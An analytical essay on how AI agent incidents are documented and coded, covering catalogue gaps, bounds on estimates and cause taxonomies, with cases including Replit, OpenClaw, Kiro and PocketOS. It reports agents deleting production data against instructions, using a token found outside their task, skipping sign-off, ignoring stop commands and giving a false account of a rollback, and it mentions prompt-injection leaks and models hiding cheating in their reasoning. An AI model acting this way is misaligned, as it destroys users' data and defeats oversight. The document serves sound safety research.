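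To answer the question about alerts, a report must include when the alert came as well as who or what raised it. In one case in the collection of Wang, Zhu and colleagues, an agent at a financial firm exported 45,000 customer records, and the system logged the export only after the data had left. A report that included the logging but not its timing would suggest better detection than the firm had. In the OpenClaw case, "undetected" would be the wrong label, because the user watched the deletions happen but her stop commands failed.

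When several sources exist, Wang, Alam and colleagues rank a company's postmortem first, followed by a vendor's confirmation, a vulnerability advisory, a researcher's disclosure, a victim's account and, last, news reports alone. This order is sensible for technical detail, but it doesn't rank sources by impartiality. The company knows the most about permissions and alerts, and it has the most to lose by describing them fully. Court proceedings can force it to disclose these details, although a complaint on its own contains only one side's allegations.

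### How often the sources are silent

AIR gives the clearest measure of these gaps. In 390 of its 487 records (80%), the sources do not mention how any control performed. Even well-documented events can lack this information, as when a source clearly establishes that an agent deleted a database but does not mention what should have stopped it. Kumar and colleagues rate 457 records as high-confidence, but only 97 of the 487 have a known control outcome, so at least 360 of the high-confidence records lack one.

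AIR's field for tool access is "unknown" in all 487 records. Public reports may contain more information than this suggests, since accounts of the PocketOS deletion describe in some detail what the token allowed. A field may be empty throughout a catalogue because the sources lack the information, because the field is strictly defined, or because the curators decided not to fill it.

In another 113 records (23%), the trigger is classed as "other" because it matched none of the seven named families, such as misuse or a malicious component. The source may still have described the trigger well. More detailed reports would not help classify those cases, but a better list of categories might.

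Missing details in reports can also force researchers to use coarser categories. Agents differ in when they need approval, whether they keep running between tasks, whether they work in the background and how widely they can act. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that reports rarely documented these properties consistently, so they used only two bands of autonomy: low, where the user takes part at each step, and high, where the agent takes the lead. The high band therefore includes both an agent that waits for the user to approve its plan and one that reports only when it has finished, even though the user could have stopped the agent that waited.

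Kumar and colleagues assign four levels of autonomy to similar public material. Some cases include enough detail to do this. For example, they class Replit's agent as semi-autonomous because it issued several consequential commands without approval for each one, within a task the user had delegated. However, they did not have a second coder assign the levels independently, so it is unknown whether the sources are detailed enough to distinguish four levels reliably.

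Databases may also omit facts that the original reports contain. Wang, Zhu and colleagues note that neither AIAAIC nor the AI Incident Database records an agent's autonomy, the number of actions between the last human input and the harm, whether a checkpoint existed, or whether anyone could undo the result. A coder who wants these facts has to look for them in the reports.

Mandatory reporting would supply only some of the missing facts. Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that are unavailable to an editor from facts that nobody can obtain. A law could compel a company to share a private log, but it could not recover records of the relevant action that were destroyed or never made. Ezell and colleagues report that the draft EU code accordingly called for the chain of events only "as far as it is reconstructable".

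Paeth and colleagues also find that reports of separate accidents involving the same vehicle model often contain no technical detail that distinguishes one accident from another. A coder who knows only that two cars crashed would have to assign both crashes the same cause, even if one car braked without reason and the other misread a stop sign.

### Wrong facts and missing facts

A coder can see that a fact is missing and enter "unknown", so missing facts tend to reduce the number of incidents that anyone can label. Wrong facts lead to confident but false labels because the coder gets no such warning.

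For the ROGUE-AI catalogue, Wang, Alam and colleagues had language-model agents check 253 incidents against the most detailed source they could open. The agents confirmed 168 (66%) as recorded and found that 76 (30%) needed a correction. Two, including the Swedish television story, conflicted with their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed.

Most of the corrections concerned a number, a date or a model's name, which would seldom change a cause label, so these figures are less worrying for cause labels than they first appear. Search agents compiled the original entries and may have introduced some of the errors themselves, so the 30% does not measure how often journalists make mistakes.

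News coverage was the only source for 29 (15%) of the 199 incidents that Wang, Alam and colleagues considered eligible for rebuilding. For those, the check could show only that the entry agreed with the coverage.

Reports can omit details that are crucial to a causal explanation. When Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt incidents offline, 51 of the 108 rebuilt versions initially caused no harm with the five models they tested. In 11 of the 51, the report had left out a necessary detail of the product. Four of the attacks depended on an interface that displayed images in the agent's reply, because loading the image sent the data to the attacker without a click. A coder who knew only that the agent had obeyed a hidden instruction would have missed the interface's role in the leak. Once the researchers supplied the missing details, 8 of the 11 reproduced the harm.

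### Why an agent's own account is weak evidence

Reports often quote an agent's explanation of what it did. Replit's agent wrote that it had deleted the database "without permission", and the agent at PocketOS wrote, "I violated every principle I was given." A model composes these statements after the event from whatever text it has available. It may have no record of why it chose a command, and an accusing question from the user makes an apology more likely.

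The rebuilt incidents give another reason for caution besides the final messages that omitted or denied harm. Wang, Alam and colleagues had another model read the transcripts of 164 harmful sessions. In 64 of them, a tool had shown the agent the hazard before it acted, but in none of the 164 did the agent's text name the hazard beforehand. If one of these agents had later claimed that it knew the risk and ignored it, nothing it wrote at the time would have supported the claim. The model that read the transcripts could have made mistakes, but only a great many would change this result.

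Reasoning traces are better evidence than later explanations because the model produces them before it acts, but they can also be unreliable. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which developers penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, and the model learned to hide the behaviour.

Coders can still use an agent's statements if they separate facts from explanations. When an agent says it deleted a database, someone can check that against the database, the tool's logs or the company's response. Replit's chief executive, for example, confirmed the deletion that its agent had admitted. The agent's claim about the rollback could also be checked, and it was false. An agent's explanation of why it acted is much harder to check, so a coder shouldn't assign a root cause from that alone. Wang, Alam and colleagues similarly use transcripts only to establish what an agent had seen before it acted.

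### How much can silence hide?

A researcher might want to know what share of AIR's records involve an agent or attacker getting past a control. AIR has a known control outcome for 97 records. Suppose, for illustration, that the control was bypassed in 48 of them. That would be 49% of the 97, but this estimate leaves out the 390 records whose sources don't include a control outcome.

The share of all 487 records that involved a bypassed control must be between about 10% and 90%. The lower bound assumes that none of those 390 records involved one (48 of 487), and the upper bound assumes that all of them did (438 of 487).

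If a catalogue has N records, the presence or absence of a feature is known for n of them, and k of those have the feature, then the true share with the feature lies between k/N and (k + N − n)/N. The gap between the bounds is (N − n)/N, the share of records where this is unknown. For AIR's control outcomes, the gap is 80 percentage points, regardless of what the 97 known records contain. For tool access, n is zero, so the bounds are 0% and 100%.

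The standard 95% confidence interval for 48 out of 97, about 40% to 59%, doesn't reflect this problem. It allows for chance in which records have a known outcome, but is calculated as if those records were otherwise typical.

A researcher who drops the records that don't mention the outcome makes the same assumption, that whether sources mention it is unrelated to what happened. Suppose 150 of the 487 records involve a bypassed control (31%), and sources mention the outcome in 48 of those 150 and in 49 of the other 337. Suppose instead that 300 records involve one (62%), and sources mention the outcome in 48 of those 300 and in 49 of the other 187. In both cases the researcher finds a bypassed control in 48 of 97 known records (49%), which is too high in the first case and too low in the second. The researcher can't tell from those 97 records which case is real.

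Whether a report mentions safeguards is probably related to the incident's cause. Kumar and colleagues observe that sources seldom report controls that hold. Journalists may also fail to mention that a safeguard was missing because nobody thought to ask about it. Both omissions would make bypassed controls look too common among records where the status of the controls is known. But companies may prefer not to reveal that someone defeated their safeguards, which would have the opposite effect.

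Researchers can narrow the bounds by making a weaker assumption and stating it openly. If they assume that between a quarter and three-quarters of the records with no information on whether a control was bypassed did involve a bypass, the range shrinks to between 30% and 70%. They can also look for the missing facts, but to narrow the range to 20 points without any assumption, they would have to establish whether a control was bypassed in 293 of those 390 records.

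The method is more informative when fewer facts are in doubt. Kumar and colleagues apply it to whether the agent itself acted, which they flag as debatable in 113 AIR records. In their original coding, an agent acted in 380 records, and 124 of those (33%) involve realized harm. They then reassigned the debatable records to produce the lowest and highest possible shares, which were 27% and 42%. Realized harm therefore occurs in a minority of the records in which an agent acted, however coders settle the debatable ones.

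## How do coding schemes handle several causes and unclear cases?

Coders can disagree about a cause even when a report is detailed. The sources may contradict each other, which more evidence can settle. But an incident may also have several causes, some more direct than others, or the codebook's categories may overlap, and more evidence doesn't resolve either problem.

In an invented example, a housing association uses an agent to pay invoices. A manager tells it to pay "the roofer", but the association has two roofing firms on file, and the agent pays 38,000 euros to the wrong one without asking which she meant. A written policy requires a second signature on payments above 5,000 euros, but the payment tool accepts the agent's order alone. Staff check payments once a quarter, so nobody notices the mistake until the unpaid firm complains five weeks later, by which time the firm that received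 the money has gone bankrupt.

### Why more evidence is not enough

The facts of this case are undisputed, yet a coder could blame the agent's guess, the manager's vague instruction, the tool's failure to apply the signature policy or the infrequent checks. Wang, Alam and colleagues note that a deletion can likewise be traced to the model's carelessness, excessive permissions or confusion about the task, each of which needs a different remedy. A fuller report on the payment would confirm all four causes and might add a fifth, such as the reason nobody connected the policy to the tool.

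Categories can overlap even when a report is complete. In AIR, the code "Tool Misuse and Exploitation" covers an agent that uses a legitimate tool unsafely "while remaining within its granted privileges", and "Identity and Privilege Abuse" covers abused authorisation. The tool allowed the payment but the written policy did not, so the choice of code depends on which of them defines the agent's privileges. Coders will disagree about this until the codebook defines "granted".

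A factual dispute is different because evidence can resolve it. If the manager claimed she had named the right firm and the agent's vendor denied it, the chat log would show who was correct.

Studies of agent logs show that coders disagree even when they have plenty of evidence. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts received the complete logs of 289 runs in which teams of agents worked on a task. They marked each step that had helped cause a failure, gave a reason and described what the agent should have done. They disagreed about which steps to mark in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, one analyst expected the agents to search the web first, another thought they could start by writing code, and the two faulted different steps.

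The researchers deliberately gave the experts no guidance on what counts as a correct strategy, so a firm rule might have led them to agree more. But missing log entries can't explain the disagreement.

Language models also disagree about root causes when they have complete logs. In *ReCast* (2026), three models each picked the root-cause step in 1,496 failed runs. Their valid answers were unanimous for 766 runs (51%), and two of the three agreed on another 346 (23%). The remaining 384 (26%) needed manual review. Some of these disagreements are probably mistakes the models made despite having the full log.

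When categories overlap, the codebook needs improving. Wang, Zhu and colleagues revised their 12 failure modes more than sixteen times. They split a mode when its incidents differed in what the user could have done, and merged modes that described the same breakdown from different positions. However, Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions and examples reduced but did not eliminate variation between people coding AI harms, partly because coders bring different cultural and personal experience.

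### Recording known and potential causes

In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2023) proposed an early scheme for incidents with several causes, the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF). The coder starts with the system's goal, which reports usually mention, then looks up earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal. The coder uses those incidents and expert knowledge to infer first which technology the system used, and then which technical faults made it fail.

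For each label, the coder selects a supporting passage from the report, explains the choice and marks the label "known" or "potential". The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page defines a known cause as one that almost certainly contributed to the failure and a potential cause as one that probably did.

Pittaras and McGregor illustrate the method with the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The coder retrieves other translation failures, considers the known weaknesses of translation models and arrives at two causes, "distributional bias" and "limited training data".

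The first 41 incidents averaged 3.78 technical causes each, so allowing only one per incident would have discarded nearly three-quarters of the cause labels. Across goals, technologies and causes together, 48.68% of labels were "known". The goal is almost always known, so the share must be lower for technologies and causes, about 39% if every goal label was "known".

Readers can use the marks to exclude the guesses, and a second coder can use the passages to check the evidence. The guesses also show that public reports are weakest on how developers trained the model. Three of the five most common potential causes on the database's page are a limited dataset, incomplete data attributes and underfitting (a model too simple for its data). None of these three is among the five most common known causes.

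One weakness is that coders consult earlier labels. If earlier coders attributed translation errors to biased data, the next coder will tend to do the same, and the label "distributional bias" will become more common in the database without any new evidence about training data. The taxonomy also covers only technical faults, so it has no category for the housing association's quarterly checks. Pittaras and McGregor planned to add perspectives from governance and human factors.

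### Choosing the nearest cause

For the ROGUE-AI catalogue, Wang, Alam and colleagues assign each incident one of nine root causes. If a report names several, they choose the one closest to the agent's decision. Deleting the wrong database counts as "wrong target" even if the task was unclear. The payment to the wrong roofer would get the same label, because the category includes wrong recipients.

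This rule gives coders a definite place to stop and makes the shares of all causes add up to 100%. It should also raise agreement between coders, though nobody appears to have tested it against other rules on the same incidents. It suits a project that rebuilds incidents to see whether current models make the same decision.

Choosing the cause closest to the decision shifts blame towards the agent and away from permissions and oversight. One of the nine causes, "unchecked authority", covers high-impact steps taken without confirmation, but coders can't use it when a cause closer to the decision also fits. Of the 72 incidents that caused harm in the field, 21 (29%) are labelled "unchecked authority" and 23 "wrong target". The published totals don't show how many of those 23 also lacked a confirmation step, but if all of them did, missing confirmation contributed to at least 44 of the 72 (61%).

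An engineer who reads only the totals could therefore underestimate the value of confirmation steps. Wang, Alam and colleagues themselves advise builders to keep production credentials out of an agent's reach, but a reader would not infer that remedy from the label "wrong target".

A codebook that tells coders to "take the nearest cause" must also define what the cause should be nearest to, or two coders could follow the rule and still choose different causes. The agent's guess about the firm was the cause nearest to its decision, but the five weeks without a check were nearest to the permanent loss, because an earlier check could have recovered the money.

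### Recording every cause

Kumar and colleagues allow an AIR record to have a code for every mechanism its sources support. They assigned 964 codes to the 451 records within the scheme's scope, and 350 of those records have more than one code. The first code listed for each record is the primary one. If a curator had already coded a record, those codes normally stay first and fixed rules add others after them. The rules supplied all the codes for 175 records. Counting only primary codes would therefore mix human judgements with rule output and leave out 513 of the 964 codes.

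Two codes on one record may describe separate faults or a single fault that fits overlapping categories. Partly for this reason, Kumar and colleagues use the codes to find cases and to check what a safety test covers, not to rank risks by how often each code appears.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues also assign every failure mode that an incident's sources support. Each mode has criteria that distinguish it from similar modes, and coders rely on observable evidence rather than inferring intentions. "Boundary violation", in which an agent goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated, applies to 261 of their 695 incidents (38%). Assigning several modes to an incident keeps failures of oversight visible alongside the agent's mistakes. However, a long investigation can support more modes than a short news item, so well-covered incidents may contribute more to the totals.

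Shares are also harder to interpret when incidents can have several labels. Suppose that 60 of 100 incidents involve excessive permissions and 50 involve a missing confirmation step. The shares add up to 110%, and fixing both problems would address between 60 and 100 incidents, depending on how many involve both. Readers can work out the exact number only if the researchers also publish how often the two labels occur together.

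### Asking separate questions about the cause

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) divides cause into three questions: whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. Coders must choose exactly one answer to each question, and "other" is always an option. Slattery and colleagues developed the taxonomy for risks described in existing frameworks, and MIT's tracker applies it to incidents.

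The roofing payment would be coded as AI, unintentional and post-deployment. Almost any accidental deletion, purchase or email by an agent in use would get the same labels, so they are easy to assign but of little help to an engineer. Prompt injection is harder to code because a human attacker intends the leak and an AI system carries it out.

The answer "other" to the first question covers both risks that arise from interaction between people and AI and risks whose cause is ambiguous or unspecified. In the 2026 version, 21% of the 1,480 coded risks have this answer, even after Slattery and colleagues excluded 136 for lack of information. A reader can't tell how many of the 21% had two causes and how many had no stated cause.

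The table applies each scheme to the payment. The labels are judgements, since none of these researchers coded the case.

| Scheme | Causes a coder may enter | Likely labels for the payment | What the labels leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittaras and McGregor | Any number, each "known" or "potential" | Technical faults behind the wrong choice of firm | The quarterly checks |
| Wang, Alam and colleagues | One, closest to the agent's decision | Wrong target | The signature policy and the checks |
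| Kumar and colleagues | Any number, with one primary | Tool misuse, perhaps also privilege abuse | The late discovery |
| Wang, Zhu and colleagues | Any number | Failure goes undetected; no effective repair | The vague instruction |
| Slattery and colleagues | One answer to each of three questions | AI, unintentional, post-deployment | Everything specific to the payment |

A scheme for agents could keep the separate questions but make them more informative by asking what was unclear in the task, what the agent got wrong, what allowed the action to go through and what should have caught it afterwards. For the payment, coders would record that the name was ambiguous, the agent chose the wrong recipient, the signature rule was not enforced and checks were infrequent. They would no longer have to decide which of the four mattered most, and the shares for each question would add up to 100% if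 coders gave one answer per question for each incident.

Broad questions of this kind may also be easier to answer consistently. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), experts agreed more closely on which component was responsible for a failure than on the step where it began. But the answers don't rank the causes, so a team with money for only one repair would still have to compare the cost and likely effect of fixing each one.

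### Splitting the boundary labels into two questions

The labels "missing", "unenforced" and "undetected" also combine two questions. The first two describe why nothing stopped the agent, while "undetected" means nobody noticed in time. Both "unenforced" and "undetected" fit the payment. If coders may choose only one label, one could pick "unenforced" because of the signature policy and another "undetected" because of the five weeks. This would lower their agreement score, although they understand the incident in the same way.

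Wang, Zhu and colleagues separate failures that occur while the agent is working from those that occur after something has gone wrong. Their modes for boundary violations and insufficient control belong to the first stage, and "failure goes undetected" belongs to the second.

A codebook could do the same with these questions:

- **Prevention:** had anyone set a limit that should have stopped the action, and did anything make the agent keep to it?
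- **Detection:** did anyone notice the action before the harm became irreversible?

For the payment, both coders would now answer "unenforced" to the first question and "no" to the second. But the first question is ambiguous here, because the association had limited how much the agent could pay without a second signature but not which firms it could pay. A coder thinking about the amount would answer "unenforced", and one thinking about the recipient would answer "missing". Coders should therefore name the limit before they classify it, and make a separate entry for each limit that would have stopped the action.

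The detection question needs more detail too. Suppose the bank had sent the manager a text message within a minute, but the transfer was already final. The answer would still be "no", even though a delay on large transfers would have helped much more than a faster alert. Wang, Zhu and colleagues have a separate mode, "no timely intervention", for failures that people can see but have no chance to stop. Coders could capture the difference by recording when someone noticed and when the harm became irreversible.

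Asking separately about limits and alerts requires more facts than assigning a single label, and public reports seldom mention alerts. But a coder who knows about the limit but not the alerts can still answer the first question and enter "unknown" for the second. With a single label, that coder would probably choose "missing" or "unenforced", and detection failures would look rarer than they are.

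### When it is unclear whether the agent acted

A coder has to decide whether an agent acted before asking why it caused harm. Kumar and colleagues give each AIR record one of four causal roles. The agent acted in 380 records, the AI system was the target in 69, a person acted on its output in 36, and the source only elicited a response in two. One borderline case is a system fetching a web resource that leaks data, which they count as the agent's action if no human choice came between.

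Such cases carry the flag for debatable agency. Without the 113 flagged records, the share of records in which an agent acted and harm was realized falls only slightly, from 33% (124 of 380 records in which an agent acted) to 32% (100 of 315).

This stability offers limited reassurance because the test doesn't show how the result would change if some of the 113 flagged records belonged in a different role, including the 48 that Kumar and colleagues had placed outside the agent-acted group. The difference between the two totals shows that the other 65 were among the 380. Removing them barely changes the result because the share involving realized harm, 24 of 65 (37%), is similar to the share among the rest.

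The range of 27% to 42%, which Kumar and colleagues obtained by reassigning the flagged records, allows for this. They got the low end by assuming that the agent acted in every flagged record without realized harm and in none with it, and the high end by assuming the reverse. The true figure is probably well inside the range, since at either extreme, whether the agent acted would depend entirely on whether anyone suffered harm.

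Researchers could use the same method for causes. If coders recorded their second choice for each debatable label, an analyst could recalculate the totals with those alternatives and see whether the most common cause changed. This check would miss any case that nobody recognised as debatable.

### Separating "unknown", "disputed" and "several"

A codebook needs three codes for cases without a single clear answer. "Unknown" means the sources don't contain the relevant fact. "Disputed" means they contain conflicting claims about it. "Several" means the facts are clear and more than one cause applies.

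In the roofing case, a coder would enter "unknown" if no source mentioned a signature policy. If the association claimed it had loaded the policy into the payment tool and the vendor denied it, the coder would enter "disputed". In the original version, the coder would enter "several", because everyone accepts that the instruction was vague and that the policy was not enforced.

When a fact is coded "unknown", a researcher can look for another source or calculate upper and lower bounds. When a fact is coded "disputed", the researcher needs evidence that both sides would have to accept, such as the tool's settings, and can run the analysis once with each account until that evidence is found. A case coded "several" needs no further investigation, but the coder should list the causes so that the code doesn't become a catch-all like "other".

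GMF's "potential" label records how confident the coder is but not why, so it does not make these distinctions. Pittaras and McGregor also interpret strong disagreement between coders as a sign that a system and its failures are opaque. This is reasonable if the coders lack facts. But the experts in the study by In and colleagues disagreed even though they had complete logs, so disagreement alone can't show that an incident needs more investigation.

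An "unknown" option can let coders avoid hard judgements, particularly if they are tired or have many records to finish. Georgetown's codebook limits the similar answer "maybe" to cases that the other answers do not settle, but such a rule works only if someone can check whether coders follow it.

A coding scheme can make an "unknown" label checkable by requiring coders to name the missing fact and list the sources they searched. A second coder can then look for that fact, and finding it would show that the label was wrong. GMF already has a similar rule for positive labels, which need supporting passages.

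Researchers can also include reports whose contents they have already checked. If 40 of 100 such reports state whether a limit existed, a coder should answer "unknown" for the other 60. A coder who answers "unknown" 75 times has missed at least 15 stated facts, and the researchers can retrain that coder or discard the labels.

Coders who mark a cause "unknown" can still record their best guess in a separate field, labeled "potential" and with a reason. An analyst can then count the established causes with and without the guesses and compare the results. Without an "unknown" option, coders would have to guess, and nobody could tell the guesses from established causes. Two coders would even appear to agree if both assumed that a safeguard did not exist because the report didn't mention it.

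## What happens when five well-known incidents are coded?

Five widely reported incidents illustrate disagreements over both facts and coding rules: the Replit deletion, the OpenClaw inbox deletion, an interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS) involving Amazon's coding agent Kiro, the PocketOS deletion, and the loss of a Swedish television season.

Most of these cases involve several limits, so the three-way boundary scheme needs a rule for choosing which one to classify. The rule here is to classify the limit that the user or owner was relying on. If nobody had set that limit, the label is "missing". Choosing a different limit would sometimes change the label.

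### Replit: one deletion, three descriptions

In the Replit case, the agent deleted live data during a code freeze, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it. Three research groups accept these facts but describe the event differently.

Kumar and colleagues list the incident as record AIR-2025-0061 and stress that the agent acted despite repeated instructions to change nothing. They use it mainly as an example of realized harm, in contrast to EchoLeak, and their scheme doesn't require a single root cause.

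Wang, Zhu and colleagues use the deletion to illustrate "insufficient control", meaning that users cannot easily pause, redirect or constrain an agent. They group it with cases in which an agent did not follow rules set before it started. Their description focuses on the user, Jason Lemkin, who had stated a rule but could not enforce it, and who learned of the deletion only when it was complete.

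Wang, Alam and colleagues treat the public account as a causal claim with five parts: a task, an environment, a hazard in that environment, an action and a harm. They count the code freeze as part of the environment and the shared database as the hazard. In their version, the agent was doing ordinary development work that happened to touch live data.

Their own labelling guide suggests a different answer, "instruction disregard", which it defines as breaking an explicit constraint from the user and illustrates with a code freeze. The guide also has the category "wrong target", for agents that act on the wrong database. A coder might choose that label if the agent mistook the live data for a development copy. But there was only one database, so the agent had no correct one to choose, and no public source establishes what the agent took it to be. Wang, Alam and colleagues do not state which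 label the case received.

The sources they cite also differ in their emphasis on the code freeze and the shared database. Masad wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted production data, which draws attention to the lack of separation between development and production. The AI Incident Database's title for the case mentions unauthorised commands during a code freeze but not the shared database. Both descriptions are accurate, but a coder who starts from Masad's post will think first of product design, while one who starts from the AI Incident Database will think first of disobedience.

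It is unclear whether the agent had separate credentials for live data. Wang, Alam and colleagues list production credentials among the things it had, but SaaStr mentions only direct access. If the agent did have separate credentials, Replit could have withheld them. If the app had a single connection to a single database, only splitting the database would have helped. Replit's configuration at the time would show which was the case.

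Under the rule used here, the relevant limit is the freeze, so the label is "unenforced". If the freeze had covered only code and not data, the label would be "missing". Lemkin's order to change nothing makes that unlikely, as does the agent's later admission, which refers to a "code and action freeze", though the original chat is better evidence. A coder who chose the separation between development and production as the relevant limit would also enter "missing", based on the same facts.

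### OpenClaw: why the deletions began and why they continued

In early 2026, a director of AI alignment at Meta asked an OpenClaw assistant to suggest which emails in her Gmail inbox she could delete. The assistant deleted more than 200 emails. The two studies that discuss the case emphasise different failures.

Wang, Alam and colleagues explain that the deletions began because the assistant lost her instruction during context compaction, when it replaced older parts of the conversation with a summary.

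Wang, Zhu and colleagues classify the failure to stop the deletions as an "intervention or handoff failure", in which somebody recognises a problem and tries to stop the agent but does not regain control. The user saw the deletions happening and sent repeated stop commands from her phone, but the agent carried on until she reached her computer and ended the process.

Both accounts can be true because they concern different moments. The agent might never have started deleting emails if the summary had kept the instruction. Even after it started, a working stop command would probably have kept the loss far below 200 emails. Developers could address the first failure by storing standing instructions where compaction cannot remove them, and the second by adding a stop control that ends the process directly instead of sending the agent another message. A mail tool that required approval for each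 batch of deletions would have guarded against both.

The public accounts don't establish whether compaction removed the instruction or why the agent kept working after the stop commands. Wang, Alam and colleagues cite a news article for the compaction explanation. The conversation history before and after the summary would show whether the instruction disappeared at that point. The stop commands may have waited in a queue until the agent finished its work, which would be a fault in the surrounding software, or the model may have received them and continued. The definition that Wang, Zhu and colleagues use covers both possibilities, so their label holds in either case.

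The boundary label is "unenforced", because the user set a limit on what the agent could do in her inbox, but nothing enforced it beyond the agent's memory of the instruction. The label would be "missing" if she had given the instruction only for an earlier task. Coders who agree on the facts could still disagree on the label, because one might reason that no limit existed once the instruction had left the agent's context. The codebook therefore has to specify whether a limit counts as set when a person states it or only while it remains in the agent's context.

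The case also exposes a gap in the scheme, even with separate questions about prevention and detection. The answer to the detection question would be "yes", which would suggest that oversight had worked. Recording the time of discovery would not help, because she had some time to act but no working way to stop the agent. A codebook for agents also needs a question about whether anyone who noticed the problem could stop it.

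### Kiro: an agent's decision or a misconfigured role

The account of Kiro's role in the AWS interruption comes from anonymous employees who spoke to the Financial Times. According to The Decoder, four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025, after engineers let Kiro change a customer-facing system. Kiro reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon then posted an internal postmortem.

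Amazon published a reply attributing the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking AWS spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customers had contacted the company about it. Amazon also said the cause was a misconfigured role (a set of permissions assigned to a user or program), and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action.

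The two accounts overlap. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* dates Amazon's statement to 20 February 2026 and points out that it neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted the environment. The employees also described permissions that were too broad. Both sides could therefore accept that an agent with excessive access deleted something important, and still disagree about whether to call the agent or its access the cause.

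Amazon's argument that any tool could have caused the same problem shows that the role was dangerous whoever used it, but not that an engineer with the same role would have chosen to delete the environment. If the employees' account is right, both the role and the choice pass the but-for test. The phrase "not AI" reflects a decision about where to stop tracing the cause, though readers could easily take it as a denial that an AI agent was involved.

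The accounts do contradict each other on the number of incidents. The employees described at least two involving AI tools, while Amazon calls the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". This affects incident counts but has little bearing on the cause of the December interruption. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon also objects to the word "outage", an objection with even less bearing on the cause.

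The most important factual question is why Kiro's change went ahead without a second person's approval. According to Futurism's *Internal Saboteur*, the engineers did not require that approval, contrary to usual practice. In Gizmodo's version, Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but this time it was working with an engineer who had broader permissions. Wang, Zhu and colleagues write that the agent inherited the engineer's access and bypassed the sign-off. A coder could attribute the incident to a breach of procedure by the engineers from the first account, a fault in the permissions from the second and misconduct by the agent from the third. Futurism and Gizmodo both retell the Financial Times's report, so their agreement on the broad outline isn't independent confirmation.

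Amazon's statement lists mandatory peer review for production access among the safeguards the company introduced after the event. This suggests that engineers had not needed a second approval before, at least for some kinds of access. If so, the sign-off was a custom they could skip, and a codebook would have to specify whether a custom counts as a limit.

The label is "unenforced", with less confidence than in the Replit case. The word "misconfigured" implies that somebody had intended the role to be narrower, so even Amazon's account describes a limit that was not enforced. The label would change to "missing" if evidence showed that the role worked as designed and that the second approval was only a habit. Amazon has not published its internal postmortem, which probably contains the answer. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at another company, told TechTarget that the event raised a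 question about how much access AWS engineers have to production, whether or not they use AI.

The description in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) gives both sides of the dispute over the cause and attributes each with "reportedly". Below it, a machine-assigned label from the MIT taxonomy names AI as the main cause. That label is meant to record which entity the sources present as the cause, but one of the record's five reports is Amazon's own statement, which presents people as the cause. The taxonomy's "other" category would have fitted better. Anyone who downloaded only the labels would not learn that Amazon disputes this one.

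### PocketOS: the agent, the token and the backups

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's production database. The founder, Jeremy Crane, published an account the next day, saying that a single command to Railway, the company's hosting provider, took nine seconds to delete the database and all volume-level backups, which are copies attached to the same storage.

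The parties largely agree on the sequence of events, which makes it possible to separate their contributions.

The agent was working on a task in staging, a test environment, when it searched for an access token. It found one in a file unrelated to the task, according to a passage from Crane's post that The Daily WTF reproduces, and used it to delete a storage volume. It is unclear how the deletion was meant to help. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a model-written monitor entry, attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task. That may be right, but a misread task does not by itself explain why the agent searched for a token outside the task's files.

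Railway issued the token. Crane wrote that nothing in Railway's token-creation process warned him that a token made for managing domains could also delete production data. Abdelwahab wrote on Railway's blog that the request was authenticated and that Railway's system honoured it like any other command. Both accounts can be true, because a system can correctly accept a valid token that has far too much authority.

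The Daily WTF criticises PocketOS for storing the token where the agent could find it. Crane says the company would never have stored it there had it known what the token could do. Railway's other customers were also divided when sungkhum asked in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* on Railway's forum about changes to the infrastructure. One reply called the scope of the tokens dangerous, and another suggested that customers who kept their keys out of random files would be fine.

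The design of deletion and backup determined how much damage a single command could do. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours, but Railway acknowledged in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware that deletions sent through its API took effect immediately, with no way to undo them. Railway has since extended the delay to API deletions. Had it been in place at the time, Crane could have reversed the agent's mistake.

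Wang, Zhu and colleagues use the case as an example of "no timely intervention", since nobody could have reacted within nine seconds. This describes Crane's situation well and suggests the delay as a remedy. In its entry, the OECD instead attributes the harm to the agent's autonomous decision, which suggests fixing the model. Neither description contains a factual error, but they would lead an engineer to do different work.

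Crane relied on the token being limited to domain management, but no such limit existed, so the label is "missing". It would be "unenforced" if Railway had offered restricted tokens, Crane had chosen one, and Railway's system had ignored the restriction. A coder who focused on the agent's instructions could also enter "unenforced", because Crane reported that the agent afterwards listed the safety rules it had broken. Anyone with access to the agent's settings could check whether those rules were there.

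Detection is hard to code because the answer depends on which harm is counted. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that by 30 April both Crane and Railway said the data had been restored. If the harm is the lost data, people noticed before it became irreversible, but if it is the roughly 30 hours of disruption to car-rental businesses, it began immediately and no recovery could undo it. The OECD's entry, dated 27 April, still lists significant data loss, so a coder who relied on it might record the loss as permanent even though Railway had reversed it.

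### The Swedish television season: did an agent act at all?

The last case may not be an agent incident. Wang, Alam and colleagues cite a technology site's headline about an unsupervised AI agent that had reportedly deleted a television show's entire edit weeks before its release. They left the case out of their verified incidents because the Swedish broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

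That decision is reasonable, but "human error" could mean either that an employee deleted the files by hand or that an employee gave an agent the wrong folder or too much access. Amazon used the similar phrase "user error" for an event in which its own employees said an agent had deleted the environment.

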